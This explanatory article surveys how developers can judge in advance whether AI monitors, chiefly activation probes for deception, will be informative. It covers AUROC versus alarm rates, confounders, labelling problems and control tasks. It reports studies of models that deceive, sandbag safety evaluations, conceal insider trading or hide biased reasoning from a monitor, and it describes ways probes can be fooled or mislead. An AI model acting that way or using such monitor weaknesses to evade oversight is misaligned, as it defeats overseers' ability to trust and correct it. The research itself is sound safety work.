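# Predicting whether an AI monitor will be informative before building it

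## What a monitor is and what it means for one to be informative

A monitor is an automated system that takes a large language model's inputs, outputs or internal states and returns a score for some property of concern, called the monitor's target. Common targets include deception by the model, harmful intent in a user's request and the model's awareness that someone is testing it. Companies that develop these models already run monitors in commercial products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one monitor screens all of the model's traffic for harmful cyber use and sends whatever it flags to a second monitor, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

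Building a monitor takes labelled examples and computing time, and responding to its alarms takes staff time, so developers want to know early whether its scores will carry information about the target. A high score on the monitor's own test data has proved a poor guide, because a number of monitors with near-perfect scores turned out to be detecting something else, such as the wording of the instructions preceding the text. Better guides exist, but they differ in how much evidence they provide and how early it is available.

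### Probes, text classifiers and feature dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes one vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that a developer trains to predict the target from the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

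At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design takes the activation vector xⱼ of each of the n tokens at one layer near the middle of the model, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

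Training adjusts w until attack prompts score high and harmless prompts score low. In use, the system intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold. The team also built more elaborate designs, partly because averaging over a very long prompt can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

A text classifier uses only the text. It can be a model trained for the job, like the second monitor at Anthropic, or a general language model prompted to do it. For comparison with their probes, Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a fixed detection prompt followed by the user's text and used its answer as the classification. Their best probes performed about as well at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error rate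 than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

Feature dictionaries also start from activations, but nobody supplies labels while they are learning. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large stock. In the version that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the network turns a vector x into a much longer list c, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from c. Training of this kind typically minimises

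‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in c, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that it stands for a single recognisable idea. Anthropic's researchers built such dictionaries for the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) lists features related to deception, sycophancy and dangerous content among the results. To get a monitor out of a dictionary, a developer looks for a feature that seems to match the target and scores text by how strongly that feature responds. Anthropic has since used dictionary features as one of its tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

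### Ranking scores and alarm rates

Most papers grade monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures ranking. Take one example at random that has the target and one that does not; AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives the first a higher score, with ties counting half. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

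where S⁺ is the score of a random positive example and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the monitor ranks examples the wrong way round.

An alarm needs a threshold as well. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above it, and the detection rate is the share of positive cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first, say at 1%, find the threshold that produces it on harmless data, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

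A monitor can do well on one kind of grade and badly on the other. Suppose a monitor scores 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers. Eight honest answers get the highest scores, followed by the 100 deceptive answers and then the other 92 honest ones. Each deceptive answer outranks 92 of the 100 honest answers, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a developer who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 5% has to set the threshold among the top eight honest answers, where the monitor catches no deception. In a test by Gao, a monitor for hijacked AI agents had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

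The two rates together determine how informative an alarm is. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that the target is present by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, the factor is 95. When the rates are equal, the factor is 1, and an alarm gives no information about whether the target is present. The factor that matters to a developer is the one in the situations where the monitor will run, and it may differ greatly from the factor on the test data.

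### The deception probes of 2025

The best-known probe with excellent scores comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, using very simple data, and tested whether the probes would recognise deception in more realistic settings.

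They tried two training sets. The first consists of instructed pairs. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), each pair contains the same true scientific statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. The second training set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the label records whether the model told the truth or deceived.

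The test situations looked quite different from both. The model concealed insider trading in one and deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations in another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the evaluation datasets. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

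The 1% false-alarm rate applies to conversations far from the subject of deception, and the rate on honest answers in situations that invite deception could be a good deal higher. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the statement that accompanied the paper, reports that the probe fired far less on the unrelated chat, which suggested to the team that it might partly detect text about deception instead of text that deceives. The probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Sometimes the scores of the individual tokens looked reasonable but their average gave the wrong verdict. In at least one case, the probe fired on a plainly honest response for no reason the team could find.

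Apollo Research compared several other probes. One trained on role-playing scenarios separated honest from deceptive answers well but did not separate deceptive answers from the control responses. A probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder did somewhat worse on everything. A third probe read the activations after the team appended a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, followed by the answer "No". It distinguished deceptive answers from controls almost perfectly. The team also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. The best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, even though the team had spent more effort improving the probes than the GPT-4o baseline.

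Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in 2025 that probes were promising but that their performance was "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Later work has supported this caution and questioned what such performance scores mean. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, a 2026 conference paper, notes spurious correlations and false alarms in probes built from instructed pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the instructed-pairs probe on answers from role-played personas and found that its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same prompt.

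### How a classifier can score 95% without reading the target

A small invented dataset shows how a prompt can produce a high score. It holds 1,000 answers from a model, 500 deceptive and 500 honest. Each answer follows one of two system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Prompt A precedes 475 of the deceptive answers and 25 of the honest ones, and Prompt B precedes the other 25 deceptive and 475 honest answers.

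A classifier that ignores the answers and flags everything after prompt A gets 475 deceptive and 475 honest cases right, so its accuracy is 95% and its AUROC is 0.95. Testing it on a random held-out part of the data does not reveal that it ignores the answers, because deceptive answers mostly follow prompt A there too. Testing it on new data in which each prompt precedes 250 deceptive and 250 honest answers does. Accuracy falls to 50%, and an alarm, which multiplied the odds of deception by 19 on the original data, no longer changes them.

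The prompt is a confounder in this dataset, meaning that it varies with the target and a monitor can score well by reading it. A classifier that relies on the prompt has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the target and may not predict the label elsewhere.

A probe can fail even when the activations also hold a genuine trace of deception. Suppose the trace points to the right label 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the prompt. A well-fitted classifier weights each clue by its log odds, which is ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 for the prompt and ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20 for the trace. The prompt outweighs the trace whenever they conflict, so the classifier makes the same decisions it would make from the prompt alone, and its accuracy on the new data is again 50%. The trace still affects the scores, so they rank examples better than chance, with an AUROC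 of about 0.70. The original 95% accuracy would have given the developer no sign of this failure.

The link is stronger in the instructed pairs than in this example. Both halves of a pair contain the same statement, and the instruction always predicts the label.

### Three questions about a score

A claim that a monitor works can mean that a classifier can decode the label, that it decodes the target rather than a correlate of it, or that the monitor adds information beyond what reading the text provides. Good evidence for one of these may not establish the others.

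An ordinary test score measures decoding, but even for that purpose it needs a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model, and probes can recover much information even from a model with random weights. A powerful probe may also have memorised its training examples.

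Whether the probe decodes the target depends on the data, because labels and examples only stand in for the property the developer cares about. Belinkov lists the gap between datasets and the tasks they represent among the method's weaknesses. He also distinguishes what a probe can read in the activations from what the model uses. Researchers found that erasing decodable properties from a model's activations did not always reduce its performance much. This distinction matters less for a monitor than for a theory of how the model works. A monitor can rely on information the model never uses, and even on a correlate, provided the link with the target holds wherever the monitor runs. A test score from the original dataset does not show that the link will hold elsewhere, so the developer has to give another reason to expect that it will.

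Comparing a probe with a text classifier matters because a model computes its activations from text. A perfect reader of the whole text would not need a probe. Actual readers are imperfect, so the gain from a probe has to be measured case by case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's system for blocking harmful requests, finds a gain from probes, which appear to pick up signals that complement those of text classifiers. A probe that only matches a text classifier may still be worth having because it takes so little compute, but that doesn't make it more informative.

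The deception probes of 2025 did very well on decoding. The results leave some doubt about whether the probes detected deception itself or something correlated with it, as Apollo Research's own remark about deception-related text shows. In the comparison with text-based monitoring, the probes did about as well as GPT-4o. Gao orders claims about monitors in a similar way, starting with a probe that ranks unseen examples well, then one that beats a competitive text-based baseline, and finally an alarm whose threshold holds up in operation. Each level requires new evidence.

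### Four moments at which evidence is available

A developer can find some problems with a monitor before any data exist by examining the definition of the target and the plan for labelling it. For example, anyone planning a deception probe has to decide whether a model that plays a liar on request is deceiving anyone. If two careful people would label the same answer differently, the finished monitor's scores will be hard to interpret.

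With data but no activations, the developer can study the labelled texts without running the monitored model. Counting how often each prompt appears with each label would reveal the confounder in the invented dataset above. Inspecting a few instructed pairs would show that only the instruction differs. These checks can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a probe would rely on it.

Next, the developer can build a pilot probe with little effort by running the model over a modest set of examples, storing the activations and fitting a simple classifier. The developer can then test the probe for memorisation and try it on examples that separate the target from a suspected confounder. A pilot can even be made from a single question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". This probe worked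 poorly on their evaluation sets, while the instructed-pairs probe did well, so a pilot's failure may be due more to its training data than to limits that would also affect a larger probe.

Before deployment, the developer can test the finished monitor on realistic traffic, with a fixed threshold and a limit on false alarms. The results come closest to what the developer wants to know, but they come when changes are most expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. They designed new kinds of probe instead of training on long prompts, which would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

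## Whether the target can be defined and labelled

A developer needs transcripts labelled "deceptive" and "honest" to train and test a deception monitor. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have transcripts it can label this way with any confidence. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai earlier helped build the Apollo Research probes.

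They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a false statement counts depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and a transcript may show neither. They set aside other misleading behaviour, such as flattery, because developers can measure it from outputs and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever someone was measuring.

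### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from animal research that ranks misleading behaviour by how strategic it is. A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body and cannot do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. Only the poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is clearly strategic. An experimenter could place the dog on the scale by testing whether it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, since persistence would suggest a habit.

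It can also be unclear whether a language model's output counts as deception. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers used rewards to train a model to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it made a decision from the summary. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but finding out would take a separate investigation. Until then, it is unclear whether a deception monitor should flag these summaries.

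Role-play also makes labels doubtful, because a model can write a character's lies without deceiving anyone, as a novelist does. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) presents a large dataset for measuring whether models lie, separately from whether their beliefs are accurate. One scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has an incident to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, and assured the president that the documents were secure. MASK's procedure counts this answer as dishonest, but the description of posture and voice suggests that the model was writing fiction.

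To test this, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open-weight model, found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual applications. When asked to guess the occupation of the person who wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher". Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have raised a suspicion the model didn't have when it played the scene. They have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario Apollo Research used to test its probes, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

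An instruction can also produce an answer that only looks deceptive. In an early version of one dataset, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that the correct answer would help the user make a bio-weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The labelling rule counted an answer as deceptive if the model chose a wrong letter here but the right one when the bio-weapon statement was removed. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do. The wrong answers may instead have come from a conflict between refusing and following the instruction to give one letter.

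This rule also assumes that a belief the model shows in one conversation persists in the next. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini kept answering as Qwen under normal questioning, and only strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak made it identify as Gemini again. When the prompt instead told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, telling it that it could stop role-playing was enough. This also nearly always worked after MASK scenarios. A dataset that labels "I am Qwen" a lie because the model calls itself Gemini elsewhere may therefore be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

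Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because they know roughly what it wants. They don't know a language model's goals or its beliefs, and a model that only converses takes no actions that could contradict its words.

### Ways around the problem

A developer can avoid questions about motive by targeting any statement that the model believes to be false. Examples of these are easier to produce, and a monitor that detects them would also be useful against strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think the idea is promising, but the developer still has to know what the model believes. The definition also leaves open whether lines in a role-play count as false statements.

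Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. If it contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But labelling by chain of thought counts any deception the model didn't write out as honest, so a monitor that only recognises written plans would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but doubt they will stay sound if later models don't write their reasoning down.

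A developer can instead train a model to hold a belief and to deny it. Someone must then check that the model acquired the belief. The methods are much the same as for any other model, but the trained denials make the check harder.

Another approach is to study dishonesty that researchers didn't set up. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3 models, which their developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. These correct answers provide evidence about belief without relying on a lie detector, but they don't establish what the model believed when it gave a particular false answer. Smith and colleagues warn that natural cases have more alternative explanations than constructed ones.

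A monitor trained on simple lies may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could confirm it without some confidently labelled examples of strategic deception. They do suggest one kind of test that needs no such labels. Two equally able models play a game that rewards lying, one of them gets the monitor, and the experimenters check whether that player wins more than half the time. Even if it does, the monitor may only have learned which role in the game usually involves lying.

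### Whether deception corresponds to anything in the activations

Even with good labels, a model's activations might not contain a general sign of deception. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) distinguish intentional descriptions of a system, which attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict its behaviour from them, from algorithmic descriptions, which explain how it computes. "The model is deceiving the user" is an intentional description, because a deceiver acts on beliefs about what someone else will think. Interpretability research has mostly produced algorithmic descriptions.

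A monitor that reads activations to detect an intentional state, such as deception, needs some link between the two. The most convenient link would be what Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence, where one internal variable matches the intentional state. They think much research assumes this without testing it. Deception might instead consist of several simpler states, such as a representation of the user's beliefs and a long-term goal, each with its own variable. The model might also use different mechanisms for different phrasings of the same question.

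In the hardest case, deception would not be located in any particular part of the model. A chess program that searches through possible continuations can be said to know that one move is better than another, but in Angelou and Smith's account this knowledge lies in the search as a whole, not in any one part of it. They compare looking for a deception variable to the mistake made by a visitor to Oxford in a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is, as if it were another building.

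Simple correspondences do sometimes exist. The best example, which Angelou and Smith themselves cite, is a direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses a request. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how researchers removed this direction from several open-weight models. The models stopped refusing harmful prompts, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little.

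In the comments on Angelou and Smith's post, one reader argued that useful progress is possible without a general theory. If a model's beliefs about facts correspond to its internal states in a simple way, a detector could catch statements that contradict those beliefs. Angelou and Smith replied that this might work for the belief that Paris is the capital of France but fail for the belief that some safeguard is adequate. A detector for known falsehoods would also miss a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. But Angelou and Smith agreed that simple correspondences could exist for some important states, and conceded that the post may have been overconfident. One reply added that building a supervised probe for a particular bad behaviour may not require solving the general problem.

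After these concessions, the argument gives a developer a reason to doubt that a given probe will work, but not enough to predict that it will fail. Experiments could help settle whether deception has a simple correspondence, but they need labels. Even a simple probe requires a working definition of its target, a point made in the same reply.

### Checking the belief before applying the label

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and they tried to build a test set whose labels rest on evidence about belief. Researchers often study lying in "model organisms", models trained to misbehave. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available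 organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed their supposed lies were false. In some families, the makers had checked only how the models behaved.

Their own 13 organisms came from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. To make an organism, the team wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. A second model corrected inconsistencies. The team then deleted the prompt and trained the original model on the corrected transcripts. The trained organisms mention the belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. The team discarded test transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

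Training could also have made the written reasoning a reflex, so the team set tasks that tested the belief indirectly. For example, a sentence about going to the bakery must take a masculine or feminine form in French. On these tasks, the gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The best earlier organism trained to assume a male user acted on that belief in 49%. The organisms that underperform at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%, because a model can often give a suitable answer without using it.

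Cooney and colleagues then tested the same detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models induced to lie by a prompt. The scores below are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
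|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pairs probe, after Apollo Research | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instructed-pairs probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of its failure came from a threshold that the team had set on ordinary chat. Training was not the main cause, since this probe's balanced accuracy was already 0.50 when the team produced the gender behaviour with a prompt alone. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused that probe's decline.

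A language model that read the full transcript, including the chain of thought, did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage because the team had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that any such test set is circular, because verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting the lie by some method. Lies that no method can find therefore never enter the data, which makes a detector's failure on verified lies more informative than its success.

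The team also used a model to check a later version of the bio-weapon dataset, which takes its questions from a published benchmark. The model's answers often differed from the official ones, conflicting with 13% of the labels on "honest" samples and 34% of those on "lying" samples. Self-reports were unreliable too. According to the online summary of *Did you lie?*, Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind Apollo Research's probes and many organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17 to 27% of questions. Cooney and colleagues also found that Apollo's released code set the threshold differently from the method in its paper. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-playing answers that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

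### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

A definition also has to say what the target excludes. Gupta and colleagues, who argue that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence, recommend defining the target in one to three sentences, in measurable terms, and listing the near misses that the definition excludes. They built datasets of near misses for deception and ran Apollo Research's instructed-pairs and role-playing probes on them.

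In some of the datasets, the model openly gives false answers by being sarcastic, playing a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or speaking as a medieval peasant with beliefs a peasant might have held. In others, it conveys someone else's lie, as when an actor recites a student's invented excuse or a translator puts an employee's false claim of illness into Spanish. Gupta and colleagues labelled all of these examples honest because the model does not try to deceive the user.

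Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic answers, the game answers and the recitals, but less than 36% of the translations and paraphrases. The role-playing probe flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, while the instructed-pairs probe flagged 4%. Recitals and translations both repeat deceptive lines, so such a line can't explain the alarms by itself, and the surrounding frame seems to matter. Both probes also flagged fairly few of the answers in the voice of a visiting alien, but some of these "falsehoods" may be true, since the sample answer that Gupta and colleagues print correctly names Russia as the largest country.

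A developer can't say what the probes' false-alarm rate is without first deciding whether the target is false statements of any kind or an intention to mislead. An alarm on a wrong answer in a game is arguably correct if the target is any false statement, but nearly all of these alarms are errors if the target is an intention to mislead.

Situational awareness presents the same difficulty as deception. Gupta and colleagues compare two benchmarks for it, one made of tasks on a Linux computer and the other mostly of written questions. A monitor's labels could depend heavily on which benchmark its developer followed.

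### Testing the labels themselves

Before collecting data, a developer can ask whether two careful people would label the same transcript the same way. In one MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. The model admitted that they knew, but invented details to make the problem sound minor. MASK's procedure labelled the answer honest because it checks only whether the staff knew. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled it a lie. Smith and colleagues found many such disagreements and frequently agreed with the language model judge.

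But graders can agree on a label that is wrong. *DeceptionBench*, a set of 150 scenarios, reports 97.1% agreement with human graders. Gupta and colleagues read the scenarios and found that 27 of them (18%) had at least one version that omitted a fact needed to recognise the deception. In one, a client asks the model to submit a certificate for a charitable donation. The fact that the donation never took place appears in the grader's notes but not in the prompt. A model could therefore submit the certificate innocently, and graders with the same notes could all label its answer deceptive.

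The developer therefore also needs a test of the label that does not use the monitor, such as Cooney and colleagues' French translations. Without one, systematic errors in the label can go unnoticed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* when they collected examples of sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original labelling rule counted every random change towards the user's view as sycophancy.

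Suppose a developer uses such a rule to label 1,000 answers for training a probe, all to questions in which the user has stated a mistaken opinion. In 400 of them, the model endorses the opinion although it gave the right answer when the developer asked neutrally, so the developer labels these answers as lies. In 200 of the 400, the model has learned the right answer and gives it every time the developer asks neutrally. In the other 200, both answers were guesses that happened to differ. The remaining 600 answers are honest and correctly labelled, so the dataset has 200 wrong labels.

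A probe that detects only whether an answer agrees with the user matches all 1,000 labels. A perfect lie detector matches 800, because it doesn't flag the 200 guesses that were labelled as lies. Training therefore favours the agreement probe, and a held-out test labelled by the same rule would score it at 100% and the perfect detector at 80%. Measured against the truth, the agreement probe flags 200 of the 800 answers that are not lies, a false-alarm rate of 25%. In a setting where models lie by denying their abilities, the agreement probe might detect no lies.

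The same number of errors would do much less harm if they were random. Suppose the developer starts with correct labels and randomly flips 20% of them. The perfect detector still matches 800. The agreement probe matches about 640 of the 800 answers it gets right and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong, or 680 in all. The true signal therefore fits the labels best, and more data would make its lead clearer. When the errors follow a pattern, more data labelled by the same rule only reinforces that pattern.

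Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. Among cases where a model judges a message differently because the message appears to be its own, 46% were unstable. The researchers suspect that a detector trained on such labels may just learn the pattern of agreement, though they did not test this directly. In the invented dataset, about half of the labelled lies come from guesses, so the developer could have found the problem before training by repeating the neutral question several times for a few dozen of them.

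## Controls on the probe: random labels, control tasks and untrained networks

Even with correct labels, a probe can score well without having learned anything about the target, because it has thousands of adjustable weights and may memorise its examples. Once a pilot probe exists, a developer can check for this by training the same probe on random labels or on the activations of an untrained network.

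### How much a linear probe can memorise

A linear probe computes w·x + b from an activation vector x and predicts "deceptive" when the result is positive. In d dimensions it has d + 1 adjustable numbers, namely the d entries of w and the offset b. Take n examples x₁, …, xₙ and give each an arbitrary label yᵢ, either +1 or −1. The probe fits every label if

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. Suppose that n is at most d + 1 and that the points are in general position, meaning here that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Then the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels.

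Because activation vectors in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, a developer with 1,000 labelled answers and one vector for each can find a linear probe that gets all 1,000 right, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the vectors contain information about the target.

A held-out test detects the simplest kind of memorising. If each answer's label were set by a coin toss, the probe would score about 50% on answers it had not seen. But the test data usually shares words, prompt templates and characters with the training data, so a probe that has memorised which label goes with each of them can do well on both.

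### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read grammar from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In one task, the probe assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

To build the matching control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and test data alike. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word in the activations and remembering its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their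 real frequencies, which makes guessing about equally easy on both tasks. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For example, a subject depends on its verb. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, under which the correct answer was always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

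Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multi-layer probes, which are small neural networks with hidden layers of 1,000 units by default. For the dependency task, the simplest probe was a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words using a single learned matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
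| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer raised real accuracy by only 0.1 points and control accuracy by more than 21, so the small gain in real accuracy could easily come from memorising. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and restored much of the selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to constrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. The dependency results are harder to interpret because the multi-layer probes were clearly more accurate there, and Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

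The larger probes also made different mistakes. They often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun.

Memorising can help a monitor. A cyberattack probe that has memorised the names of hacking tools will benefit if those names come up in use. The risk is that a probe memorises things that will not recur, such as the prompt templates in its training set.

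### Random labels for a monitor's data

Belinkov points out that these control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A label such as "deceptive" usually applies to a whole answer, so assigning random labels to words would test the wrong kind of memorization. The developer needs to assign the random labels to whatever recurs in the monitor's data, such as templates, personas, topics or positions in the text.

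Suppose 1,000 answers come from 50 scenario templates, with 20 answers each. Half of the templates always lead to deception and half never do. A random split puts answers from nearly every template into both the training and the test data. For the control, the developer assigns each template one random label for all 20 of its answers and trains the probe again. If the probe scores 0.99 on the real labels and 0.98 on the random ones, recognising the 50 templates is enough to explain the real score. The developer can then keep whole templates out of the training data and test the probe on them. Any remaining success must come from something the templates share, although it may still not be deception.

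Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls of this kind for positions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and stored the activations at every token of the reasoning. They then reran each question, telling the model to answer immediately, and replaced its last activation before the answer with a stored one. They labelled the stored activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

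Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The origin control tests whether position is detectable by giving every activation at a given position, such as the 40th token, the same random label. Probes trained on these labels reached 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so the activations contain some information about position.

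The within-position control tests how much of the real result position could explain. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. With the shuffled labels, the probes scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so position accounts for little of the average result. It accounts for more in some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, for example, Llama's probe scored 0.88 with the real labels and about 0.70 with the shuffled ones.

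A developer can shuffle labels within templates or personas in the same way, if the label varies within them. The role-playing scenarios used for deception probes may meet this condition, since their labels depend on what the model did. However, each control tests for only the property it was designed around. Shuffling within positions cannot rule out that Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes respond to something else, such as whether the current token is a number.

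### Other measures of what a probe contributes

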